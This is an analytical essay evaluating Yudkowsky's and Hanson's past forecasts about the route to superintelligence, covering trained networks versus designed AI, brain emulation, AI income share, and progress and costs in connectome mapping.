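Yudkowsky said more about trained networks in late 2021, in a series of written conversations that MIRI published. In one, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked whether GPT-3's abilities supported Paul Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expected AI to improve fairly smoothly until it transformed the world. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was some evidence for "the Dario viewpoint", which seemed close to Christiano's. He meant Dario Amodei, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on language models and by then ran Anthropic. Yudkowsky credited Amodei because Amodei seemed to have made something like a prediction in advance.

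After GPT-3, Yudkowsky still did not believe that someone could simply extend its design to 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, train it on 10¹³ examples and get human-equivalent performance. At 10¹⁶ operations per example, a figure he mentioned a few minutes later, that run would take 10²⁹ operations. That is about 5,000 times the estimate for GPT-4, so his doubt was about a much larger increase than the next round of scaling.

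The figures came from a recent attempt to estimate the cost of AGI partly by analogy with the brain, and Yudkowsky objected much as he had to such analogies in 2008. He pointed out that brains and computers both consume watts, but use them in such different ways that you can infer almost nothing about one's power use from the other's, and he expected the same to be true of computation. He also said he had specific ideas for reaching AGI without just scaling up "Stack More Layers", his nickname for the prevailing method. He would not describe them, because a correct theory would help people build something dangerous and an incorrect one would not support any argument. His reason is coherent, but nobody can check whether the ideas were any good.

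Other remarks in the conversation are easier to check. Ngo observed that it was hard to give a neural network more computing power while it was answering a question. Yudkowsky answered that designs with this weakness would probably need improving, and that someone would plausibly invent the improvements before scaling to general intelligence became practical. By 2024 companies had got around the weakness by having models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Yudkowsky was right that the design would need improving, but the improved models were still transformers trained by gradient descent, so the invention extended the trained-network route rather than replacing it.

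Yudkowsky's prediction about science held up less well. Ngo asked how good narrow systems could become at research before anyone built an AGI. Yudkowsky suspected that if gradient descent made a system competent without making it very generally intelligent, the system would be worse at science than a "village idiot". Ngo called this a strong prediction, though Yudkowsky said he had not thought much about the question. Yudkowsky also thought that a model that could repeat good arguments from the internet, but not produce good ones that no expert had made before, might hold its own against a professor of economics and still be unable to do science.

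The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis contained an argument that no mathematician had made before, which fits poorly with what Yudkowsky told Ngo. Trained networks may be able to contribute to original research without much general intelligence, in which case his prediction was wrong, or training may have given them a good deal of it, which is further than he expected the method to go.

Yudkowsky made one smaller concession in the same conversation. He had long argued that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is tiny on any scale that includes mice and superintelligences, so an AI would cross it quickly. He said he now thought the distance was a little wider, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional strength to beating the world's best, even after the company had a method that scaled.

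In a separate conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky listed people who had made bold and correct predictions about AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had predicted that deep learning would work at all, and then that he could use it to master Go. Amodei had predicted that stacking more layers by brute force would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead of petering out. Calling these predictions bold implies that they had a serious chance of being wrong, and Yudkowsky did not say that he had foreseen either result. He did claim to have done better than Hanson in their old debate.

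Christiano offered to bet against Yudkowsky on several subjects. He complained that Yudkowsky was underconfident that AI would continue to scale up, and suggested betting on future spending and the size of particular laboratories. He also complained that Yudkowsky's dates for AGI were generally too early. These complaints are consistent, because someone can doubt the leading method and still expect AGI soon if they think a better one may be found at any time. Yudkowsky said his model did not rule out the world starting to end in 2025.

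### GPT-4 and "zero to two breakthroughs"

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky said he had previously told people that stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to AGI. He said GPT-4 had gone further than he thought this paradigm would, and that people should say "oops" when they notice something like that. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. In another interview that year, he said more mildly that GPT-4 was "a bit beyond in some ways" what he had expected of the approach.

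In the Fridman interview, Yudkowsky admitted only to having been wrong about how far transformers would go, the same doubt he had expressed to Ngo. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, so he was taking back something he had said within the previous six years. Some critics have cited the interview as proof that he used to think neural networks would not work, but it does not settle what he meant by his 2008 posts. He was still admitting to more than the error of timing that Gwern attributes to him, because he had expected the method to reach a limit, whatever the date.

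The interview also partly answers Bouchard's complaint that Yudkowsky never explained his change of mind. Yudkowsky said he changed it because GPT-4 could do things he had not expected from its design. He did not say which part of his view of intelligence had led him to expect less, and this would matter to anyone deciding how far to trust the rest of that view.

In his 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence was zero to two breakthroughs the size of transformers away, the estimate that Bouchard contrasted with the 2008 posts. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he called it a "wild guess" and said that nobody could calculate the date. By including zero, he conceded that superintelligence might not need another breakthrough of that size. Two years earlier, he had doubted that the existing design would be enough even at enormous scale.

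The rest of the guess is less informative about the route, because Yudkowsky estimated how big the missing ideas are but did not specify what kind they are. The transformer was a new way of arranging a trained network. Two more inventions of that kind would leave AI on its current route, but two equally important inventions of another kind might change it. Yudkowsky gave no date and did not say how likely zero was compared with two.

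### From research to policy

GPT-4 and its immediate predecessor also impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible to them that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. In the autumn of 2023, most of the institute's researchers estimated how long AGI would take to arrive. The median estimate was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier of 52.

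MIRI then turned away from the work it was known for and made public communication and policy change its top priority, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI (2025) counted the Yudkowsky and Soares book and a draft international agreement among the main products of the new strategy. By autumn 2026, MIRI was also compiling Chinese statements on AI governance, and Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed a policy article by Aaron Scher on its behalf.

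This is a large reversal for an organisation that in 2013 wanted a team to build a safe self-improving AI before its rivals built an unsafe one. MIRI had also reversed itself earlier. Yudkowsky and two donors founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would be more moral. He decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute changed course around 2003. MIRI later described its work from 2000 to about 2022 as mainly research on avoiding catastrophe, which leaves out its original aim.

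The turn to policy is only indirect evidence about the expected route to superintelligence, because a group that had run out of promising research and thought time was short might have turned to policy whatever kind of AI was in the lead. The policies themselves are stronger evidence. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. That proposal targets the trained-network route. It would do much less to stop a few people with a clever design and an ordinary computer, which is closer to what he used to worry about.

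### What the 2025 book gives up

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, with a long online supplement that answers readers' questions. In one answer, *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don't even understand intelligence?*, they write that the idea that people need to understand intelligence to produce it "doesn't hold water", though understanding might help in practice. They argue that AI companies have gone a long way using gradient descent, which does not require anyone to understand intelligence, and that natural selection produced human minds without understanding them.

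Yudkowsky had already accepted the point about natural selection in 2008. Since then, a practical method has emerged that works without a theory of intelligence, and he accepts that it works. The book therefore gives up the practical version of the old claim that building AI requires such a theory. It answers the claim as a sceptic's objection and does not mention that Yudkowsky's own posts had encouraged readers to believe something very like it.

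They have also replaced his doubts about scaling with agnosticism. Their answer to *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* is that it isn't clear. An LLM, or large language model, is a trained network of the GPT kind. They note that people used to say LLMs could think only in a single pass, but the models now produce long chains of reasoning and then review them. They add that if LLMs do not reach superintelligence, other approaches may do so soon. They say they discuss LLMs because that approach currently works, and because studying it shows how little anyone knows about the minds it produces.

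Another entry, *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, says that current models have only about 1% as many weights as a human brain has synapses, and suggests that knowing this may make it easier to see why AI will not stay at its present level. Yudkowsky had spent years attacking people who reasoned from the size of the brain to the prospects of AI. He was usually attacking a specific forecast, and the entry uses the comparison only as an illustration, but a reader who finds it persuasive is reasoning much as the enthusiasts of 2008 did.

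Yudkowsky still holds that building AI safely requires understanding. *"Obvious" Insights Take Time* argues that doing AI right will probably take many insights, and that even an insight that looks simple afterwards can take decades of work. Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2008 from the history of backpropagation. He then thought that people would probably need a deep understanding of intelligence both to build an AI and to make it safe. He now thinks they need it only to make it safe, which makes the situation look worse to him, because nothing forces the builders to wait until they have it.

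### Is the last step still to come?

The first superintelligence might not be a language model, so someone who expected a different route can say their prediction has not failed yet. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this possibility open. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain's algorithms might inspire future AI, is confident that the first superintelligence will not be a language model.

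*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a version of the old scenario in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. Byrnes says that LLMs will never become superintelligent, whatever further training or software companies add to them. He argues that something in the human brain can found companies and invent new sciences without outside help, and that its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome. He thinks most of this ability comes from the cortex, which he describes as a mostly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Nobody knows how that algorithm works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered. Byrnes expects it to need very little computing power, and guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level.

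Byrnes also expects the final progress to superintelligence to be quick. A language model gains useful abilities early by imitating what people have written, but he thinks imitation can't naturally take it beyond existing human knowledge. A system that learns from scratch has to reach human level by itself, and whatever gets it there should take it further. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far beyond. Byrnes estimates that superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research after the first impressive system of the new kind, and will arrive within two years of it. He estimates that the same progress takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario.

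If Byrnes is right, parts of Yudkowsky's old picture will look much better than they do now, especially the small team, the modest computer and the sudden jump. Yudkowsky would also get some credit for thinking that a discovery about intelligence had to come first. But the route would not be the one he expected. Byrnes's system begins as a random network-like learner, acquires its knowledge through training, and does not depend on rewriting its own code to become more capable. Byrnes explicitly disagrees with Yudkowsky about self-rewriting, arguing that by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly, it already has the general ability that matters. An AI modelled on the cortex would be closer to what the neural network enthusiasts of 2008 hoped for than to a seed AI.

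Some prominent researchers share Byrnes's view that LLMs are not enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that scaling LLMs would not lead to human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the age of scaling had given way to another age of research. The article also reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

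New paradigms also differ in how far they depart from existing methods. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pictures AI systems as an evolutionary tree whose branching points include neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chains of reasoning in 2024. He uses the tree to argue that needing a new paradigm does not make AGI distant, but it also helps in judging who was right. If the first superintelligence comes from a branch that split from today's models after 2010, it will still be a large trained network, and the old expectation of a designed self-improving AI will have failed even though LLMs were not the last step. For that expectation to be right, the system's makers would have to understand how it worked, which would probably require a much earlier branch.

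### What would refute it

The expectation that a designed self-improving AI would arrive first will be proved wrong if developers train a superintelligence and cannot explain how it works. Anyone who thinks that event might kill everybody would want an earlier test. The supplement's answer that the future of LLMs "isn't clear" fits every outcome, so it cannot be proved wrong. That answer is reasonable when you don't know, but it means Yudkowsky and Soares will deserve no special credit if LLMs stall.

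Byrnes's forecast is easier to prove wrong because he names a specific task. He wrote in 2025 that existing AI systems could not write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help, and he expects that no LLM ever will. He also expects LLMs to remain research tools, like programming libraries, and never to become autonomous researchers comparable to people. That forecast would fail if LLMs invented the next AI paradigm largely by themselves, but he says he is not sure he would care, since the new kind of AI would be just as dangerous whoever invented it.

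Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time. Alpöge and Claude proved it in 2026, but another hard problem could take its place in his analogy. The proof is a bigger problem for his claim about imitation. It was outside existing human knowledge, so either imitation can take models further than he claimed or models have another way past that limit. They probably do have another way, because companies also train them by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. Byrnes knew about that method in 2025 and expected it to fall short of superintelligence as well. His comparison with a programming library also looks strained, because Claude made crucial suggestions late in the proof, which a library does not do.

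The proof does little to rule out his main claim. Mathematics suits trial and error unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof, and no such check exists for a business plan. Alpöge also guided the search. In June 2026, several months before the proof, Byrnes said he regretted having written about LLMs reaching a "plateau". He observed that chess engines get better every year and will never take over the world, and that LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that are essential. This is a fair clarification, but it makes his view harder to test, because he can count any success among the things he expected LLMs to improve at, unless he has said beforehand that they would stay bad at it. He has also said that he has never published a full case against LLMs and does not plan to, so outsiders cannot assess all of his reasons.

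Evidence can make an expectation much less likely without refuting it. Suppose that in 2023 someone thought trained networks were as likely to lead to superintelligence as to stop short of it, and gave a 40% chance that such a network would help to prove a famous conjecture by the end of 2026 if networks would lead to superintelligence, but a 10% chance if they would stop short. After the proof, they should think superintelligence four times as likely as stopping short, which puts it at 80%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Byrnes would choose others. But anyone who thought such a proof more likely if networks could reach superintelligence should now think it more likely that they can.

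MIRI's policy work is also poorly suited to the future Byrnes expects. He thinks that if one graphics card is enough, tens of thousands of groups worldwide will be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, and knowing where all the large data centres are will help governments only marginally. If he is right, a moratorium on large training runs might still delay superintelligence, but it would mostly target the wrong people.

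## Hanson's forecast that brain emulations would come first

Robin Hanson thought engineers would probably copy the human brain before anyone wrote software to match it. He never believed that a small team would discover how intelligence works and suddenly overtake everyone else. He has put numbers on parts of this view and offered to bet on it, which makes it easier to check than most of what Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks.

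Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes the world he expected brain emulations, or ems, to create. In it, an employer trains an em to do a job and copies it a million times. Once ems became cheap, "within perhaps a century" according to the book's website, they would take most jobs from humans, and the world economy might double every few weeks.

### Why copying might be quicker than writing

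Hanson compared writing software as capable as a brain with copying a brain, and he thought writing it would take much longer than most people assumed, partly because technology mostly improves through many small innovations. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with the research group AI Impacts, he discussed how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps. The most cited academic papers receive only a small part of all citations, and locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. Big insights occur, but they usually need many smaller ones before they work. Hanson thought intelligence was similar, a large collection of tools, none of them fully general, so he did not expect one discovery to supply it.

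If progress is smooth, its past speed is a guide to its future speed. Hanson collected AI researchers' estimates of how far their fields had come, and concluded in 2012 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. For example, if a researcher estimated that twenty years of work had covered a tenth of the distance, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace.

In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson also explained why he thought programmers would find the brain so hard to match. Because evolution could not load new software into spare memory, it could add an ability only by growing more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, by deleting something, or by finding a more compact way to represent what was already there. He argued that eons of this pressure had produced code that is tangled and hard to take apart, but very well integrated.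 Programmers, by contrast, have plenty of memory but little time, so they start from scratch and write modules that depend on one another as little as possible. When years of changes have made the code too fragile to edit, they rewrite it.

He had used a more vivid comparison in a mailing list exchange called *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). Hanson thought that working out how to write a general mind from examples of human brains would be hard for the same reason that it would be very hard to work out how to write a general financial program from dozens of tangled, decades-old ones, given only in machine-readable form without their source code. Rafal Smigrodzki, the list member he was arguing with, replied that reasoning by analogy is tricky and that ems would not be much like today's software.

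But someone can run the old financial programs without understanding them, as long as they have a copy and a machine that can run it. Hanson thought emulation similarly needs scans, models of brain cells and computing power, but not a theory of how thought works.

Readers of Overcoming Bias disagreed about this step. One argued that a practical emulation would have to take shortcuts, and that anybody who knew which shortcuts were safe would understand the mind well enough to use the same principles in an AI. Another thought the need for such understanding depended on how many types of parts a brain has. If it has many parts but only a few types, as a circuit does, a scan could capture most of the design without anyone understanding it. If the types are numerous and subtle, much more of the work would be research.

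Even if Hanson was right about emulation, it would come first only if other kinds of AI were slow to arrive. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, called this one of the book's most important assumptions. It also reported Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson had rejected formal surveys of AI researchers in favour of informal ones that suited his view better. In 2019 Hanson explained why he did not trust researchers' typical forecast that computers would be able to do nearly everything in 40 or 50 years. When asked when most people would lose their jobs, researchers gave dates about twice as far off, and Hanson thought the two answers should nearly match.

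Hanson based his rough date for the whole transition on economic history. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he said that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging and every thousand years under farming, and now doubles every fifteen years. The doubling time therefore shrank by a factor of about 250 and then by a factor of about 67. Another change of similar size would bring it down to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson thought the trend pointed to such a change in the next century or so. Two past accelerations are weak evidence for a trend, and they do not show what would cause a third. Ems could cause one, because factories could then produce workers as well as goods, but so could any other machine that can do human work.

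### What the 5% and the 80% refer to

Hanson wrote in the book that if his key assumptions held, he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations. Without that condition, he expected at least 5%. If we treat these minimums as his actual estimates, and suppose the analysis would be useless if any assumption failed, they imply about a one in six chance that all the assumptions would hold. He made several assumptions, so he could still have thought emulation was more likely than not to come first. But he wasn't presenting the world of the book as the most probable future.

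In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson was much more confident, giving an unconditional 80% chance that the book would be a useful guide. This was not a forecast that ems would beat other kinds of AI, or a judgment on language models. One reader asked what had happened in the last three years to take him from 5% to 80%, which puts the post in about 2019, a year before GPT-3. A reply, apparently from Hanson, told the reader to take him at his word about the theoretical arguments in the post.

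Those arguments start from the fact that old technologies often long survive beside new ones. People still walk although they have cars, and still build with wood although they have steel. But air conditioning has almost completely replaced thick walls and fans in rich, hot countries. Hanson thought an old technology lasts longer when people use it in many different settings and when both the old and the new technology come in many varieties. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expected brains to remain better at some of it for a long time.

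The human brain is at a large disadvantage in this competition because its hardware hardly improves, while computers get faster and cheaper. Emulation would remove that disadvantage by running brain software on computers too. Hanson expected ems to take back many of the jobs that humans had recently lost to computers, so he allowed that other software might already do much of the work humans once did before the first em appeared. His 80% forecast holds only if ems earn a sizeable share of income when they arrive, and he thought the book would still be relevant if that share were only 10% of the world's total.

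Hanson offered to bet on this at even odds, wagering that ems would earn more than an agreed share of world income within an agreed number of economic doublings after they became as cheap as the median human worker. He suggested fewer than ten doublings. Ten would take 150 years at today's rate, but only ten months if the economy doubled every month. One reader proposed a limit of ten doublings or ten years, whichever was shorter. The time limit starts only when ems become that cheap, so if they never do, the bet never ends and Hanson cannot lose it, even though his 80% estimate was meant to cover that possibility too.

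A later reader of the post thought Hanson's exact mechanism was unlikely but found the book's economics useful for imagining a world with abundant language models. A company can train a model once and run a million copies of it, as employers in Hanson's book would do with an em. His claims about the effects of cheap, copyable workers may therefore apply to trained networks, but his claims about how ems would love, work and live together depend much more on ems having human minds. If the economic claims apply, the book would partly meet its looser standard of usefully informing future situations, but that would not win Hanson the bet.

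### What he has said since GPT-3

After language models became famous, the media company Blaze Media asked six people for the year by which they were 50% confident that a machine would match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain. Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, answered that this would probably happen around 2150. He was very uncertain about the date but "pretty sure" that such a machine would not arrive within thirty years, and he again offered to bet. He guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach that level first. His answer is undated, but he named GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the systems in the news and did not mention ChatGPT, so he probably wrote it in 2022 or early 2023.

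Hanson had changed his forecast, though hardly in his critics' direction. In 2008 he predicted that emulation would take two to six decades, which meant it would arrive between 2028 and 2068. His median date of 2150 for human-level machines also applies to ems, because an em as capable as its human original would count as one. He had therefore pushed his expected date for emulation back by at least eighty years, and was now fairly sure that it would not happen in roughly the first half of his original range.

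Hanson had also conceded some ground by calling emulation only "a bit more likely" to come first. He was now treating language models as a serious rival, though his 2008 list of feasible approaches did not mention them. He gave no probability in 2008 for emulation coming first, so it is impossible to tell how far his odds have shifted.

Hanson has kept arguing about AI risk in public. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, written by a critic, quotes a post in which he recapped his position and put the economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". His list of media appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes conversations on AI risk with Katja Grace, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, all in the first half of May 2023. He also wrote an essay on AI fears for the magazine Quillette that year, and in 2024 he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira,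 who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. The television series Closer To Truth released an interview with him in 2025, *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models*. In 2026 he gave a talk in Puerto Rico with the same title as his book, *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026). The title suggests that he still thinks the scenario is worth presenting ten years after the book, but a new probability would be better evidence of what he now believes.

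Other forecasters have moved the opposite way in 2026. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, several well-known people pushed their AGI dates later during 2025, but everyone it tracked who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Hanson's median of 2150 has therefore become more unusual since he gave it, though this does not refute it, because forecasters often move together and can all be wrong.

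### Code that nobody wrote

Hanson was right that programmers would not match the brain by hand. But this was a good reason to expect emulation first only if there was no third way to get code as good as the brain's. Machine learning, which later produced the leading AI systems, gets one sentence in his post on brain code, where he says that a few parts of artificial code come from statistical analysis of large datasets.

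Hanson's own theory helps to explain why they could. He thought brains became well integrated because evolution had to fit increasing ability into a limited amount of tissue. A neural network is under similar pressure during training. It has a fixed number of weights and is trained on far more text than it could store word for word, so training favours compact representations that serve many purposes at once. The trained network is much closer to Hanson's description of a brain than to his description of software, because its knowledge is spread across densely linked connections that nobody can easily divide into independent parts.

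Language models also resemble brains in a way that Hanson could not have had in mind. He observed that people do their most general thinking slowly, one step at a time, with the whole brain contributing to each step. Language models reason in much the same way, producing one word fragment at a time and using the network's many units in parallel for each. These resemblances weaken his reason for thinking that artificial code would take so long to become as well integrated as a brain, though they don't show that networks have reached that point.

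Hanson also used his theory to predict that "code-cubed", or code written by other artificial code, would be even more modular and badly organised than what people write, and would become obsolete faster. He was thinking of output such as a compiler's, which programmers regenerate from scratch whenever the original changes, and a reader confirmed that this was common with automatically generated code. But the weights of a neural network also fit Hanson's definition, since a training program sets them. His prediction about modularity was wrong for them. His prediction about obsolescence holds up better, because companies have often trained a major new model from scratch instead of editing the old one.

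The success of trained networks partly supports Hanson's view that progress comes in small steps. Abilities have grown over years, several companies have stayed close to one another in ability, and each improvement has required a great deal of engineering. But GPT-3 gained its varied abilities from training on a single task, which counts against his view that intelligence is a collection of specific tools.

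This also matters for the 80% forecast. In the same post, Hanson wrote that technologies that completely displace their rivals more often come from one or a few key innovations and have "some simple essential commonality". He did not think artificial software fit this pattern, which is partly why he expected brains to keep many tasks. But companies use much the same procedure to train networks for language, images and computer code, so trained networks do have something simple in common. By Hanson's rule, they are more likely to displace brains completely than the varied, handwritten software he had in mind.

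In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that he could change his view of intelligence if he saw examples of a big innovation that greatly improved a system's performance. The transformer is an obvious candidate. He could reply that much of the later improvement came from companies gradually spending more on computing power. That would be a reasonable defence of smooth progress, but not of the slow pace he inferred from it.

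None of this affects Hanson's claim that copying a brain requires no theory of thought. Whether that claim is true depends mostly on progress in neuroscience and brain scanning. But even if he is right, that is no longer enough to make emulation come first. Readers had argued about whether it would in the comments on his 2019 post. One wrote that planes are not simulated birds, and that exact copies of brains would "arrive late to the party" and have little economic importance. Another pointed out that people used carrier pigeons for thousands of years before they had planes. So far, AI has developed as the first reader expected.

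### Impressive demonstrations and AI's share of income

Hanson distrusts excitement about AI partly because he once acted on it. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about dramatic new demonstrations and concluded that machines must be close to human-level thinking. He left graduate school for Silicon Valley and spent nine years on AI research. He now says that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, that each time many people thought human-level AI was close, and that he has learned his lesson.

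Hanson's warning against treating your own surprise as a measure of progress is sensible, but it has less force against the systems of 2026 than it had against AlphaGo, because new demonstrations need not be like the old ones. Discussing AlphaGo in 2019, he suggested a way to tell them apart when he said that an experienced researcher would list the simplifying assumptions that had made the problem easier. The list is long for Go, where the rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and there is no doubt about who has won. It is much shorter for an AI agent that edits a large existing program, because people wrote that program for their own purposes and did not simplify it for a machine. Mathematical proof keeps one big simplification, since a computer can check the answer.

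Hanson prefers to track income rather than demonstrations. In his answer to Blaze Media, he wrote that human workers earn far more than machines, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. He thinks it will be time to worry about AI displacing people when AI's share of income becomes high. When he wrote, that share was very low and rising very slowly.

The companies that develop AI still earn far less than 1% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. But it is hard to argue that their share is rising slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than personal computer companies' revenue did at the same stage. For anyone who wants a warning, the speed of growth matters more than the current share, because a share of 0.1% that doubled every year would still be below 1% after three years but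 would pass 10% within seven.

AI's share of income may also be a poor measure of how much human work it can do. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026) says he believes that about ten people using AI could now do most of what thirty-five staff did in his time at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which he used to run. He says he may be wrong and that many of his former colleagues disliked the idea. If the government cut the staff to ten, it would stop paying twenty-five salaries, but the AI company would receive only its usage fees, which could be a small fraction of those salaries if competition kept prices down. Hanson's measure would then include that small payment but leave out most of the displaced work.

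The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) uses a model to suggest another reason the share might stay low, in *AI与我们的经济未来* (the Chinese translation of his article on AI and our economic future). Jones compares the economy to a chain. Its tasks depend on one another, so the ones machines cannot yet do limit total output, however cheap the rest become. He thinks these weak links could delay AI's largest effects for decades. If AI eventually removes nearly all of them, annual growth per person in the United States, which has averaged about 2% for 150 years, might exceed 5%. Jones went on leave to work for Anthropic in June 2026, after finishing the article.

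In an economy like this, much of the income goes to whoever does the tasks that are still scarce. AI could take over most kinds of work and still earn little, because that work has become cheap, while people earn a lot from the work that is left. AI's share of income might rise steeply only when the last weak links are disappearing. This fits Hanson's belief that displacement will be gradual. Arvind Narayanan (2026) similarly argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But anyone who waits for AI's share of income to become high before worrying might get the warning very late.

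Whether Hanson's 80% forecast comes true could depend on the same weak links. If people still do those tasks when emulation becomes cheap, ems could take them over and earn a large share of world income, even after trained networks have done most other work for decades. But ems will earn very little if AI has learned to do those tasks by then.

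## What has become of the case for brain emulation

Trained networks are now so far ahead that most people who still take brain emulation seriously don't argue that it will come first. Some say it will come later, perhaps with AI's help. Some say it is the safer route and worth funding even if it is unlikely to come first. Others say language models are already a loose kind of emulation because they learn from human writing, so much of what Hanson wrote about ems applies to them. These claims are independent, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

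### What the 2008 roadmap asked for

The technical case goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), in which Sandberg and Bostrom planned to scan a brain, model it in software, and simulate a body and surroundings for it. The builders would need a full inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation would be infeasible if, at every level of detail, there were finer details that a modeller could not safely ignore.

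The computing power an emulation needs depends heavily on the level of detail it must reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. Most participants at their 2007 workshop expected to need something between a network of simple spiking neurons, with a strength for each connection, and a model that also tracks electrical currents and chemical concentrations inside each neuron. They thought this would require scans with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. By the roadmap's estimates, a computer would need 10¹⁸ operations per second to run the spiking network in real time, 10²² to include the currents and 10²⁵ to include the chemistry as well.

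Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if a model of the electrical currents in neurons was detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. They extrapolated these dates from the price of computing, so the dates indicate when the hardware would be ready, and the data might take longer. They also mentioned that AI might overtake emulation.

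### Mapping the wiring

In 2008 the only animal with a complete connectome, a map of every neuron and the synapses that connect them, was a tiny worm. The largest maps now available are these:

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Largest map at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 (whole body) | whole nervous system, about ten times over |
| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 | whole brain, and in one male the nerve cord too |
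| Mouse | about 70 million | about 0.2% of the brain, only partly proofread |
| Human | about 86 billion | about a millionth of the brain, with 104 neurons fully proofread |

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents a map of a fly brain with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) added a map of a male fly. That map has 166,700 neurons, according to MRC-LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, and includes the nerve cord, which carries the brain's commands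 towards the legs and wings.

Progress on mammals is slower. In 1979 Francis Crick said it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came close to achieving this in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched film clips, then cut that part of its brain into almost 28,000 slices. Staff watched the cutting machine in shifts for twelve days, and five microscopes took six months to image the slices, which contained more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

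Mapping brains has become much cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that the cost per neuron was $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But mammalian neurons are bigger and more branched, and proofreading one from a mouse can take forty hours. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts the cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. For a whole-brain map to cost a billion dollars, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

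Schons thinks the mouse figure is within reach. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. He now expects the entire map to cost between $100 million and a few hundred million. One reason is expansion microscopy, in which a polymer swells the tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Another is PATHFINDER, a neural network from Google that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about eighty, so progress on trained networks is already speeding up work on the older, rival route of brain emulation.

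Schons's optimistic guess is that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date twenty to fifty years later. Even his optimistic cost for a human emulation depends on further savings, because he extrapolates from current prices that the wiring diagram of one human brain would cost about $100 billion.

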